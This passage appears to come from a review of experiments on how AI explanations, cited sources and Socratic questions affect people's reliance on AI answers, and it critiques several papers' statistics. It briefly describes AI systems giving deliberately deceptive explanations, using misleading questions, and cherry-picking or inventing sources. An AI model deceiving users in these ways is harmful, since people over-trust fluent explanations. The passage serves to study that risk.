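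The researchers also report that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were more susceptible to deceptive explanations of false headlines. They cite a coefficient of 0.18 and suggest overconfidence as a possible cause. The MIT Media Lab summary repeats this claim. But 0.18 is again an interaction term, and adding the other terms gives a different result.

| Feedback on a false headline | Change in belief per standard deviation of self-rated knowledge |
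|---|---|
| Honest verdict | −0.11 |
| Honest verdict and explanation | −0.18 |
| Deceptive verdict | −0.16 |
| Deceptive verdict and explanation | −0.05 |

In the first three situations, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable believed false headlines a little less. With a deceptive explanation, most of this advantage disappeared, but they did not believe false headlines more than other people did. They seem to have rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, which may have affected their ratings.

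Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The text gives trust coefficients of 0.38 and −0.64, but the table gives 0.35 and −0.58. The methods section attributes 23,840 ratings to 589 people, but at 20 headlines each they would have given 11,780. The larger number comes from the preprint, which also counted the trivia participants and reported 1,192 people in total, though its two groups add up to 1,199. These discrepancies make the finer results harder to rely on, but the main result doesn't depend on the inconsistent figures, because two separate tables give the same average ratings for people who saw explanations.

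### Explanations turned into questions

*AI Enhanced Reasoning*, an MIT thesis by Danry (2023), had already examined both people's susceptibility to deceptive explanations and a possible remedy. To prompt people to think for themselves, the AI asks them a question about an argument instead of telling them what is wrong with it.

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether short arguments were logically valid. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you!* describes one of these arguments, that violent video games cause aggression because a player had stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike. An AI might explain that a single case can't establish a general cause, or it might ask whether a single case can and leave the person to find the flaw.

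People were better at recognising flawed arguments when they saw questions than when they saw explanations or had no help. According to Danry and colleagues, the explanations in this comparison came from an AI that was always correct. Copying the AI would therefore have given people the right answer every time, yet they did better with questions that left the answer to them. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* also reports that the questions made people more inclined to check information against other sources. (It gives the number of participants as 210.)

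The reported gain concerns flawed arguments, so it could come from general suspicion instead of better discernment. The wish to check other sources could also come from general suspicion.

The task also differs from judging the news. A reader can recognise a bad inference from the argument alone, so a well-chosen question can direct them to the flaw. No question about the logic of the Poland explanation would reveal that Biden had visited the troops, though a question could still help by prompting the reader to look for a source.

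Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a guide for designers, recommends questions like these, partly based on the 2023 study. It warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's intended users. Danry and colleagues warn that an AI could also use questions to deceive. Misleading questions might create false memories, and people might find the deception harder to notice when they have reached the false conclusion themselves.

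## Chatbot answers: explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots give wrong answers without anyone telling them to, unlike the AI in the headline experiments. They also usually support their answers with narrative explanations, even when the user doesn't ask, and these can sound just as good when the answer is wrong.

### Checking claims with ChatGPT

An early experiment tested whether such explanations help people check facts. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, trying to make them as hard to judge as possible.

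Five groups of 16 people took part. The first saw only the claims, and the second also saw ten Wikipedia passages retrieved by a search program. The third saw a verdict and explanation from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and drew on the same passages. The fourth saw both the passages and the explanation. The fifth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, a setup the researchers liken to a single-turn debate.

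ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged correctly.

| What people saw | All claims | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | about 69% | 73% | 56% |

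(The two "about" figures are estimates from the other columns.)

On average, people were as accurate with ChatGPT's explanations as with the passages, and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim.

Adding the passages to the explanation did little to fix this. When ChatGPT was wrong, accuracy rose from 35% with the explanation alone to 43% with both. This rise was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15), although the paper's introduction describes it as a significant improvement. People seemed to read the passages, since they took 2.7 minutes per claim, but they still scored 11 points lower in these cases than people who had only the passages.

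Arguments for both sides reduced overreliance. Compared with a single explanation, they raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points when ChatGPT was wrong but lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. At those rates, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if ChatGPT is right less than 60% of the time.

The explanations were hard to judge because ChatGPT could argue well for either side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. ChatGPT repeated that ranking when arguing for the claim, and correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against it. Someone who doesn't follow baseball can't tell from the two explanations which ranking ChatGPT made up.

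The experiment had no group that saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so the verdict alone may account for much of the drop to 35%, as it did in the headline experiment.

### Sixteen people talking to ChatGPT

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues included the missing comparison in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. Participants could send as many messages as they liked and check any sources ChatGPT provided, but could not search the web themselves.

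ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 cases, and people accepted it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine. They were slightly more confident when they agreed with a wrong answer (6.15 on a seven-point scale) than when they agreed with a right one (5.97).

The researchers then had people try the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT for a step-by-step explanation or telling it that it was wrong. People changed their answer in only three of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

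Checking sources seemed more useful. Over both rounds, people gave the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One person was asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT's answer used the wrong board size, which the person discovered only from the sources.

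### Eight answers from Theta

Sixteen people were too few to test any of this, so the researchers used the sessions to design a preregistered experiment with 308 participants. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions, each after seeing a response from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers had prepared the responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, a search engine built on language models.

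Each of Theta's answers was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw each of the eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time. Nobody learned during the experiment whether an answer was right.

| Theta's response | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
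| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The negative numbers come from the choice of questions. The researchers wanted people to need Theta's help, so they kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. The wrong answer to such a question usually sounds more plausible than the right one, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the numbers themselves.

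Explanations raised agreement with right answers by about nine points and with wrong answers by about seven, averaged over responses with and without sources. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two effects. The same pattern appeared with the beer reviews, but these explanations are of the kind people read every day.

People also couldn't tell good justifications from bad ones. When answers came without sources, they rated the justifications for right answers 5.52 out of seven on average, and those for wrong answers 5.51. Explanations also made them less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it explained the answer.

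Sources had a different effect. When answers had no explanation, adding sources raised agreement with right answers by six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. The difference between these effects was significant (*p* = 0.002). A change like this improves accuracy regardless of how often the AI is right.

Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on the chatbot's accuracy. In this experiment, adding one raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong answers by 8.7, so it would help if the chatbot were right more than about 57% of the time. If people reacted to a chatbot that was right 90% of the time as they did to Theta, they would score about 74% with both and 69% with sources alone. Sources alone are best for catching errors, but they help people less in accepting right answers that sound unlikely.

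### Links that nobody opened

Participants opened a source link in only 26% of the cases where they had one, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37% of the time if they opened a link, 24% if they saw links but opened none, and about 20% if Theta provided no links.

Opening a link probably helped, but people chose whether to open one, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. Even after opening a page, they followed Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time.

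Links can persuade people even when they don't open them. Some participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they went against Theta's answer when it came without links. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of seven, but fewer people followed Theta.

The sources in this experiment were also unusually good. All the links worked and led to relevant pages that were usually accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that real chatbots sometimes invent sources or make statements that their sources don't support. Users who don't open the links wouldn't notice, so bad sources might make wrong answers more convincing.

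### Longer explanations

If explanations persuade people partly by looking thorough, longer ones should persuade them more. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a language model's answers to specialist multiple-choice questions or trivia and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right.

In the experiment on length, 179 people saw three kinds of response. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest responses, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", without an explanation. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long.

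The researchers measured discernment by how often a person gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone who can't tell them apart scores 0.5, and someone who always can scores 1. People averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. The statistical test gave moderate support for there being no real difference, so the longer explanations raised people's confidence without improving their discernment.

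Both scores are very low, partly because the study varied how sure each response sounded regardless of how sure the model was, so the wording could mislead people. With the models' ordinary explanations, 122 other participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60, which is still poor.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of about 0.75 to 0.78, but their explanations conveyed little of this information to readers.

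Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People judged those answers more accurately, but they did not choose the right answer more often on the multiple-choice questions. Like Marvin's users, they still had to work out the right answer themselves.

### Explanation and evidence

Explanations and sources both look like support for a chatbot's answer, but the chatbot writes the explanation itself and can produce one for any answer it gives. A source document can serve as evidence because a person can check it independently of the chatbot, and its text would be the same if the chatbot had given the opposite answer.

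While collecting their material, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and also why the wrong answer was correct, and it did both. They made the same requests to Perplexity AI to get sources, and the pages it found tended to contain accurate information even when it was asked to support the wrong answer.

Many users miss this distinction. In the think-aloud sessions, nine of the 16 people thought ChatGPT's responses described, at least roughly, how it had reached its answer. One of them considered the citation an explanation because it implied that ChatGPT had got the information from that source, which nobody can confirm by reading the response.

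In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) examined when people use an AI's explanation and when they use the evidence. They gave 208 people eight claims to assess, each with a language model's verdict, a certainty percentage and two documents the model had used. People could click to open each document on the same screen. They could either use the AI's verdict or say the claim needed more research.

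One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model classified the claim as false, and one version of its explanation quoted a passage from the documents saying that a windmill on a good site could generate that much within three years. Readers have to trust that the quotation is real and fairly chosen unless they open the document and check.

A third of the participants saw explanations like this, which justified the verdict. Another third saw explanations of why the model was more or less certain, and the rest saw only the verdict and percentage.

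| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

People opened the documents far more often than Theta's users opened links. Only three of the 208 people opened no documents. Checking took little effort, as it did with the coloured line in the mazes.

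The explanations partly replaced the evidence. People who had an explanation were less likely to open all the evidence, and they said they based about 60% of their decisions at least partly on the explanation. They also used explanations somewhat more when the AI was right than when it was wrong. People who trusted the AI more tended to use the explanations more and the evidence less. This could leave errors uncaught, because the people most inclined to accept a wrong verdict were also the least likely to use the documents that might show it was wrong.

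In written comments, people said that an explanation served as a summary when it matched the documents, and that they could tell from a mismatch that the AI had misread something.

Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can easily see the evidence. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it. Explanations of the verdict raised the use of wrong verdicts by four points, close to the 4.6 points that Theta's explanations added without sources. The four-point increase was not significant, but with 69 people in each of those groups, the experiment could easily have missed an effect that small.

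Everyone in the experiment also had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents themselves reduced overreliance. Participants could choose more research without penalty, whereas Theta's users had to commit to an answer. People outside an experiment often don't have time for more research and can't hand it to someone else.

Participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the verdict alone, although neither measurably improved their decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by Jingyi Sun that includes this study, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its utility, meaning whether it helps people achieve their goal. Asking users whether they found an explanation helpful is a poor way to measure its utility.

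Evidence that the system selects is only partly independent of the system. Warren and colleagues warn that a system could cherry-pick passages or quote them out of context, and that people would find this harder to notice in longer documents. Their participants didn't know where the documents came from, and some treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

Sources can mislead even when they are selected honestly. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten retrieved passages lacked some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims. On those claims, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6%, and people who relied on the passages also became less accurate. A person who checks an answer against the same passages that led the model to a wrong answer may well make the same mistake.

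### Contradictions as a warning

People who have only the explanation can still check it for contradictions. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, some participants judged a claim correctly even though they saw a wrong explanation without the passages. They most often did so by spotting a contradiction in the explanation (40.7% of cases). One true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as the Bronx.

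Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

People followed wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself (*p* = 0.002). With no explanation, they followed them about 73% of the time. A contradiction therefore seems to have removed the explanation's persuasive effect without making people much warier than they were with no explanation.

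This evidence comes from only three questions, and Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so those answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. The contradictions also gave readers the right answer, through the figures for Brazil and the details of Hughes's death and burial. A contradiction that showed only that something was wrong would probably help less.

How people think of the system may affect whether they notice contradictions. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In a follow-up study with 604 participants, people who saw the machine video were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.

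Contradictions are also harder to notice in longer responses. Kim and colleagues found the contradictions by comparing every pair of statements in each response, and thought most people could notice them because the responses were under 180 words and needed no special knowledge. A response with 12 statements has 66 pairs to compare, but one with 50 has 1,225. The researchers suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions.

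Such software would help less as models become more consistent, because there would be fewer contradictions to find. If all of Theta's wrong explanations had been consistent, and people had reacted to them as they did to the consistent ones, they would have followed about 83% of the explained wrong answers instead of 80%. The difference is small because even in these 2024 responses, only a quarter of the wrong explanations contained contradictions. A more consistent model that made half as many errors would still mislead people much less often overall. But each remaining error would be harder to catch, and readers could no longer take a coherent explanation as a sign that the answer was right.

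In the think-aloud sessions, some people lost confidence when they asked ChatGPT again and it changed its answer, and others gained confidence when it repeated the same answer. If a model makes the same mistake every time, asking again will reassure people without exposing the mistake.

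## Medical students: a model of why explanations amplify errors

A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models what happens when people treat a good explanation as a sign of good advice, and reports an experiment with medical students. Explanations raised the students' belief in the right answer by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong.

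### Fifteen patients and three questions

The 257 students were in their fourth to sixth year at a medical school attached to Zhongnan Hospital in China. Each worked through 15 cases that the researchers drew at random from a bank of 817 exam questions. For each case, the student had to pick the one correct treatment from five options. In one case, a 68-year-old heart attack survivor had very high levels of triglycerides, a fat in the blood, and needed a drug to lower his blood fats.

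The advice came from GPT-4o, which had answered 73.4% of the 817 questions correctly. The students averaged 61.7% on ten warm-up questions. The researchers split them at random into four groups of 64 or 65. Two groups saw a single recommended drug, and the other two saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% atorvastatin and 30% fenofibrate. One group in each pair also saw a narrative explanation. The explanation for the man with the heart attack compared his blood results with the recommended limits and gave reasons for choosing a statin such as atorvastatin first.

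Every case involved three questions:

1. Before seeing the advice, students spread 100 percentage points over the five drugs according to how likely each was to be right.
2. They then predicted how certain they would be after seeing the advice.
3. After seeing the advice, they spread the 100 points again.

Certainty here is the sum of the squared probabilities. It is 0.2 for someone who gives each drug 20% and 1 for someone who gives one drug 100%.

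For the first and third questions, students earned up to 2 yuan under a rule that rewards honesty:

payment = 2 − Σ (probability given to a drug − 1 if that drug is right, or 0 if it is wrong)²

Suppose a student thinks drug B has a 70% chance of being right and drug E has 30%. They would earn 1.58 yuan on average if they reported exactly that, but only 1.40 if they exaggerated and put everything on B. Students also earned money for a charity that helps patients, so their answers affected other people.

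The payment for the second question was less well designed. Students earned up to 2 yuan if their final certainty matched their prediction, but they set their final percentages themselves. A student who had predicted high certainty therefore had a small incentive to report high certainty at the end.

### How much should advice change a belief?

The model's standard is Bayes' rule, the formula for how far new evidence should change a belief. It assumes that the AI is right 73% of the time and that, when it is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the four wrong drugs. It therefore picks any particular wrong drug with probability 0.27 ÷ 4 = 0.0675. For the drug the AI recommends,

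belief after = (belief before × 0.73) ÷ (belief before × 0.73 + (1 − belief before) × 0.0675)

A student who gave the drug a 30% chance beforehand should now give it 0.219 ÷ 0.266, or 82%.

Khanna and colleagues also run the formula backwards, to find how accurate a student must think the AI is. If *a* is the belief before the advice and *b* the belief after it,

implied accuracy = [*b* × (1 − *a*) ÷ 4] ÷ [*a* × (1 − *b*) + *b* × (1 − *a*) ÷ 4]

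A student who moves from 30% to 85% is treating the AI as 77% accurate. Khanna and colleagues use the same two numbers as an illustration but put the implied accuracy at about 85%, which doesn't follow from their formula. This student overrates the AI by four points, rather than the twelve points implied by the 85% figure.

An explanation enters the model as a weight on the recommended drug:

weight = exp(*λ* × *q*)

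Here *q* is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and *λ* is how susceptible the person is to explanations. Someone with *λ* = 0 ignores explanations, so the weight is 1. With *λ* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.8, the weight is about 1.5. Each 0.73 in Bayes' rule then becomes 0.73 × 1.5.

Giving the AI's advice the same weight can help or harm the student, depending on whether the advice is right. In one invented case, the AI recommends the right drug, which the student had given a 30% chance of being right. In another, the student had given the right drug a 50% chance, but the AI recommends a wrong one that the student had given a 20% chance.

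| AI's advice | Belief in the right drug before | After advice alone | After advice with a weight of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 30% | 82% | 87% |
| Wrong | 50% | 17% | 12% |

The explanation adds five points in the first case and removes about five in the second. The wrong advice itself removes 33 points, even though the student follows Bayes' rule perfectly.

A weight above 1 can be correct. Suppose 60% of right advice comes with a polished explanation but only 30% of wrong advice does. A polished explanation then doubles the odds that the advice is right, so the correct weight is 2. If polished explanations are equally common for right and wrong advice, the correct weight is 1, and people who are impressed by the polish will trust the advice too much.

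Explanations from other people seem to carry some of this information. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier draft of the paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, cites Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024), who studied people giving each other financial advice. They found that explanations helped accurate information spread more than inaccurate information, largely because people gave richer explanations for right answers. A person who is guessing may also hesitate or hedge, which a language model often doesn't do.

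### An assumption that nobody measured

The model predicts equal amplification only if *q* is the same on average for right and wrong advice. Khanna and colleagues assumed this without measuring it. They reasoned that the AI generates its explanation without access to the true answer, so the explanation can't be better when its advice is right.

That argument overlooks the difficulty of the case, since a case that is hard for the AI may lead to both a wrong answer and a weaker explanation. The chatbot Theta's explanations sometimes contradicted themselves, but only when its answers were wrong. The earlier draft states that AI explanations for right and wrong advice do not differ significantly in richness, but gives no data to support this. The researchers could have tested this claim by asking other students to rate the explanations without telling them which advice was right.

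The students' belief changes provide indirect evidence. The table shows the average accuracy they seemed to attribute to the AI and the weight that would explain the difference.

| AI's advice | Implied accuracy, advice alone | Implied accuracy, with explanation | Approximate weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 83.9% | 88.2% | 1.4 |
| Wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% | 1.2 |

The weights are rough because they come from averages, but they suggest that explanations made both correct and incorrect advice more persuasive, perhaps with a slightly larger effect for correct advice. This is close to what the model predicts. The weights don't show that the explanations seemed equally good, because only the product of *λ* and *q* affects the weight.

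The table also shows that explanations added 4.3 points to how much students overrated the AI when it was right. Khanna and colleagues prominently report that students treated explained AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. That figure covers only the cases where the AI was right, and students overrated the AI by 10.9 points in those cases even without an explanation. The instructions had told students only that the AI was more than 70% accurate, so assuming 80% was consistent with what they knew.

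### Effects on right and wrong advice

The main outcome was the average probability that students gave to the right drug after seeing the advice.

| AI's advice | Student's first choice | Advice alone | With explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All students | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | 74.6% | 88.4% | +13.8 |
| Wrong | All students | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |
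| Wrong | Right | 35.7% | 21.3% | −14.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% | −1.3 |

The AI was right in about 73% of cases, so explanations raised belief in the right drug by an average of 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points. By the break-even rule, explanations would help on average with any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time, if students reacted to it in the same way.

Khanna and colleagues argue that the problem will get worse as language models improve, because their explanations will become more persuasive. But better models also make fewer errors. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and the two effects had stayed the same, the net gain would have been 5.2 points.

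Explanations made the most difference when the student and the AI disagreed. Students who had first chosen the right drug gave it about 80% before they saw wrong advice. The advice alone cut this to 36%, and advice with an explanation cut it to 21%. As in the headline experiment, the wrong answer caused most of the harm and the explanation added to it.

In the model, explanations give students no new information, so the large gain among those who started with the wrong drug comes only from trusting the AI more. But an explanation that mentions the recommended limit for a blood test may remind a student of something they had forgotten, which would be a good reason to change their mind. The experiment can't separate these two possibilities. A comparison with empty or irrelevant explanations of the same length would help.

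Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations also impaired discernment. They measured how far each student's five percentages moved after the advice. Explanations increased this movement more when the AI was wrong (0.084 units) than when it was right (0.030). But students had less to change when the AI was right. Judging by the averages in the table, about 60% of their first choices were already correct then, compared with about 30% when the AI was wrong.

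The result is different for implied accuracy, which takes these starting points into account. Without explanations, students treated right advice as if it came from an AI 8.1 points more accurate than the one giving wrong advice. With explanations, the gap was 9.0 points, so explanations seem to have left discernment about the same.

### Certainty about wrong answers

Explanations also made students more certain, whether or not the AI was right. Average certainty rose from 0.890 to 0.922 when it was right and from 0.840 to 0.886 when it was wrong. A student would score 0.886 by putting 94% on one drug and 6% on another, yet students who saw explanations for wrong advice put an average of only 9.4% on the right drug. The gap in certainty between right and wrong advice shrank from 5.0 points to 3.6, so students' certainty became a slightly poorer guide to whether the AI had misled them.

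This could matter in a hospital, because a doctor who feels sure is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague. The experiment offered neither option, so it can't show how often that would happen.

Showing probabilities is a common suggestion for keeping people cautious. Khanna and colleagues expected it to reduce the harm from explanations, but report that it increased the harm.

| What students saw | AI right, no explanation | AI right, explanation | AI wrong, no explanation | AI wrong, explanation |
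|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered belief in the right drug by 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 among those who saw a single answer. The researchers suggest that a convincing explanation leads people to treat an uncertain prediction as certain. However, given the published standard errors (2.4 and 2.1), the 3.5-point gap between the two effects could easily have arisen by chance.

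The students who saw probabilities also did better after wrong advice. Even with an explanation, they believed in the right drug slightly more than students who saw a single answer and no explanation. One likely reason is that their display named a second drug, which was sometimes the right one. Because their belief in the right drug was higher to begin with, an explanation could lower it by more. In the model, the two formats carry the same information, which would be true only if the AI divided the remaining probability evenly among the other four drugs.

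### Which students gained and lost

Khanna and colleagues then divided the students by how accurate and how certain they were before seeing the advice. The last column combines the two effects for an AI that is right 73% of the time.

| Students | Effect when AI right | Effect when AI wrong | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, more certain | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.1 |
| More accurate, less certain | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
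| Less accurate, more certain | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Less accurate, less certain | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

The paper calls the second group "humble experts" and the third "overconfident novices", though all of them were students. It describes the pattern as a paradox, in which explanations help students whose confidence is unjustified and harm those with sound judgement.

A simpler account works even if everyone responds to explanations in the same way. When the AI is wrong, students who know the right drug have more belief in it to lose. After wrong advice without an explanation, the humble experts still put 22.4% of their belief in the right drug. The overconfident novices put only 8.6% in it, so the novices could not have lost 12 points. When the AI is right, the students furthest from the answer have the most to gain.

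The evidence for the different groups is also uneven. Khanna and colleagues' analysis was exploratory. More certain students gained significantly more from explanations of correct advice. But the extra harm to more accurate students when the AI was wrong was 9.3 points, with a standard error of 6.3, so it could be due to chance.

### Would it pay to withhold explanations?

Khanna and colleagues conclude from these differences that showing everyone an explanation is wasteful. They assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year worldwide and a cost of $11,000 per diagnostic error. They estimate that always showing explanations is worth $1.82 billion a year, and that showing them only to less accurate users is worth $2.59 billion, or 43% more.

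The figures don't match the paper's own formula. A gain of 3.3 points on 500 million diagnoses is 16.5 million fewer errors, which at $11,000 each comes to $181.5 billion, a hundred times the published value. The paper also compares each policy with an ideal in which people see explanations only when the AI is right. It puts the gain from this ideal at 6.3 points, but that gain would apply only to the 73% of cases where the AI is right, so averaged over all cases it is 4.6 points. Explaining everything then achieves about 71% of the ideal gain, not 52%.

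A third mistake is to compare the targeted policies' gains within subgroups with the overall gain from explaining everything, which reverses the ranking. Explaining only to less accurate users gains an estimated 4.7 points among those users, but they are half the total, so the average gain over everyone is about 2.3 points. Showing explanations only when the AI is confident gains 4.4 points in the 52% of cases where it applies, which also comes to about 2.3 points overall. Both are less than the 3.3 points gained by explaining everything.

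Withholding explanations from a group helps only if that group does worse with them, and the evidence for that is weak here. The appendix lists a net loss of 2.0 points for the most accurate quarter of students. But it also lists a gain of 4.2 points from explanations of right advice and a loss of 10.0 points from explanations of wrong advice. With an AI that is 73% accurate, those figures give a net gain of 0.4 points.

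Explaining only confident advice might work with a system that is more accurate when it is more confident, as Marvin was on the beer reviews. But in the published version, GPT-4o was right in 74.4% of the cases above the confidence threshold, barely more than its overall 73.4%. The earlier draft put its accuracy above the threshold at 91%. Khanna and colleagues also gave different values for the policies in that draft, which is another reason not to rely on the estimates.

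### What the European AI Act requires

Khanna and colleagues say the European Union's AI Act mandates universal explanation, citing Article 13. That article requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Makers must also supply instructions that cover the system's characteristics, such as its accuracy and limitations. The article doesn't require an explanation with every piece of advice, though a maker might choose to comply by providing one.

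Article 14, on human oversight, requires makers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, the danger the experiment demonstrates. An explanation that led doctors to accept more errors would make that requirement harder to meet.

Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to an explanation after it has been made. If the decision rests on certain high-risk systems, they can ask the organisation responsible to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This may help a rejected job applicant challenge the outcome, but it doesn't determine what the decision-maker sees beforehand. The right covers a list of uses such as hiring and credit, so it excludes diagnostic software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

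None of these duties applied when the paper came out in 2025. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has since moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

The experiment therefore shows that adding explanations is a poor substitute for checking how people use them, though not that the Act harms patients. Khanna and colleagues also recommend that regulators ask developers for randomised trials showing that their explanations improve decisions. This is their most useful proposal, and it doesn't depend on the welfare figures.

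### A trial that found harm without benefit

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 111 novice medical students, while correct explanations did not significantly raise it.

The students, in three groups of 37, answered 25 multiple-choice questions based on patient cases from the American medical licensing exam. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the trial, one group had reliable help from a language model, another had help that sounded authoritative but was flawed, and the control group had no AI help.

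If so, the trial measured something different from what Khanna and colleagues measured. They compared advice with and without an explanation, so they could isolate the explanation's effect. Comparing misleading AI help with no help measures the combined effect of a wrong answer and the argument for it. In the Chinese experiment, the wrong answer alone accounted for most of the harm.

The lack of benefit from reliable help is harder to explain, because students should have scored higher just by following it. Perhaps novices didn't trust it enough or couldn't apply it. Khanna and colleagues' students were in their clinical years and may have found medical explanations easier to follow.

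A trial of this size could easily miss a real improvement. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, which is only a guess, a trial with two groups of 37 would detect a gain of 6.3 points about six times in ten. Taken literally, the result would mean that no AI could be accurate enough for such explanations to help overall, because they would have no benefit to offset any harm from the misleading ones.

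## Skin and radiology images: lay people and doctors compared

Practising doctors might resist misleading explanations better than medical students, who are novices. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gave lay people and primary care physicians the same kinds of AI help with photographs of skin. Narrative explanations seemed to make lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it.

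*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's summary of the published version, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, gives the same main figures as the preprint, rounded.

### Four kinds of help

The 623 lay people decided whether each photograph showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They first completed a tutorial on the usual warning signs, such as an irregular border or several colours. Each person judged 12 images from a pool split evenly between melanomas and moles, and between light and dark skin. The AI correctly classified 10 of the 12, which was close to its real accuracy.

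The 153 physicians had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, most of which showed one of four conditions, such as Lyme disease or atopic dermatitis. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

Everyone saw the AI's prediction, and the researchers varied what came with it:

- **Bare prediction:** the diagnosis and a confidence figure.
- **Heat map:** colours over the parts of the image that contributed most to the prediction.
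- **Similar images:** three photographs with the same diagnosis as the prediction.
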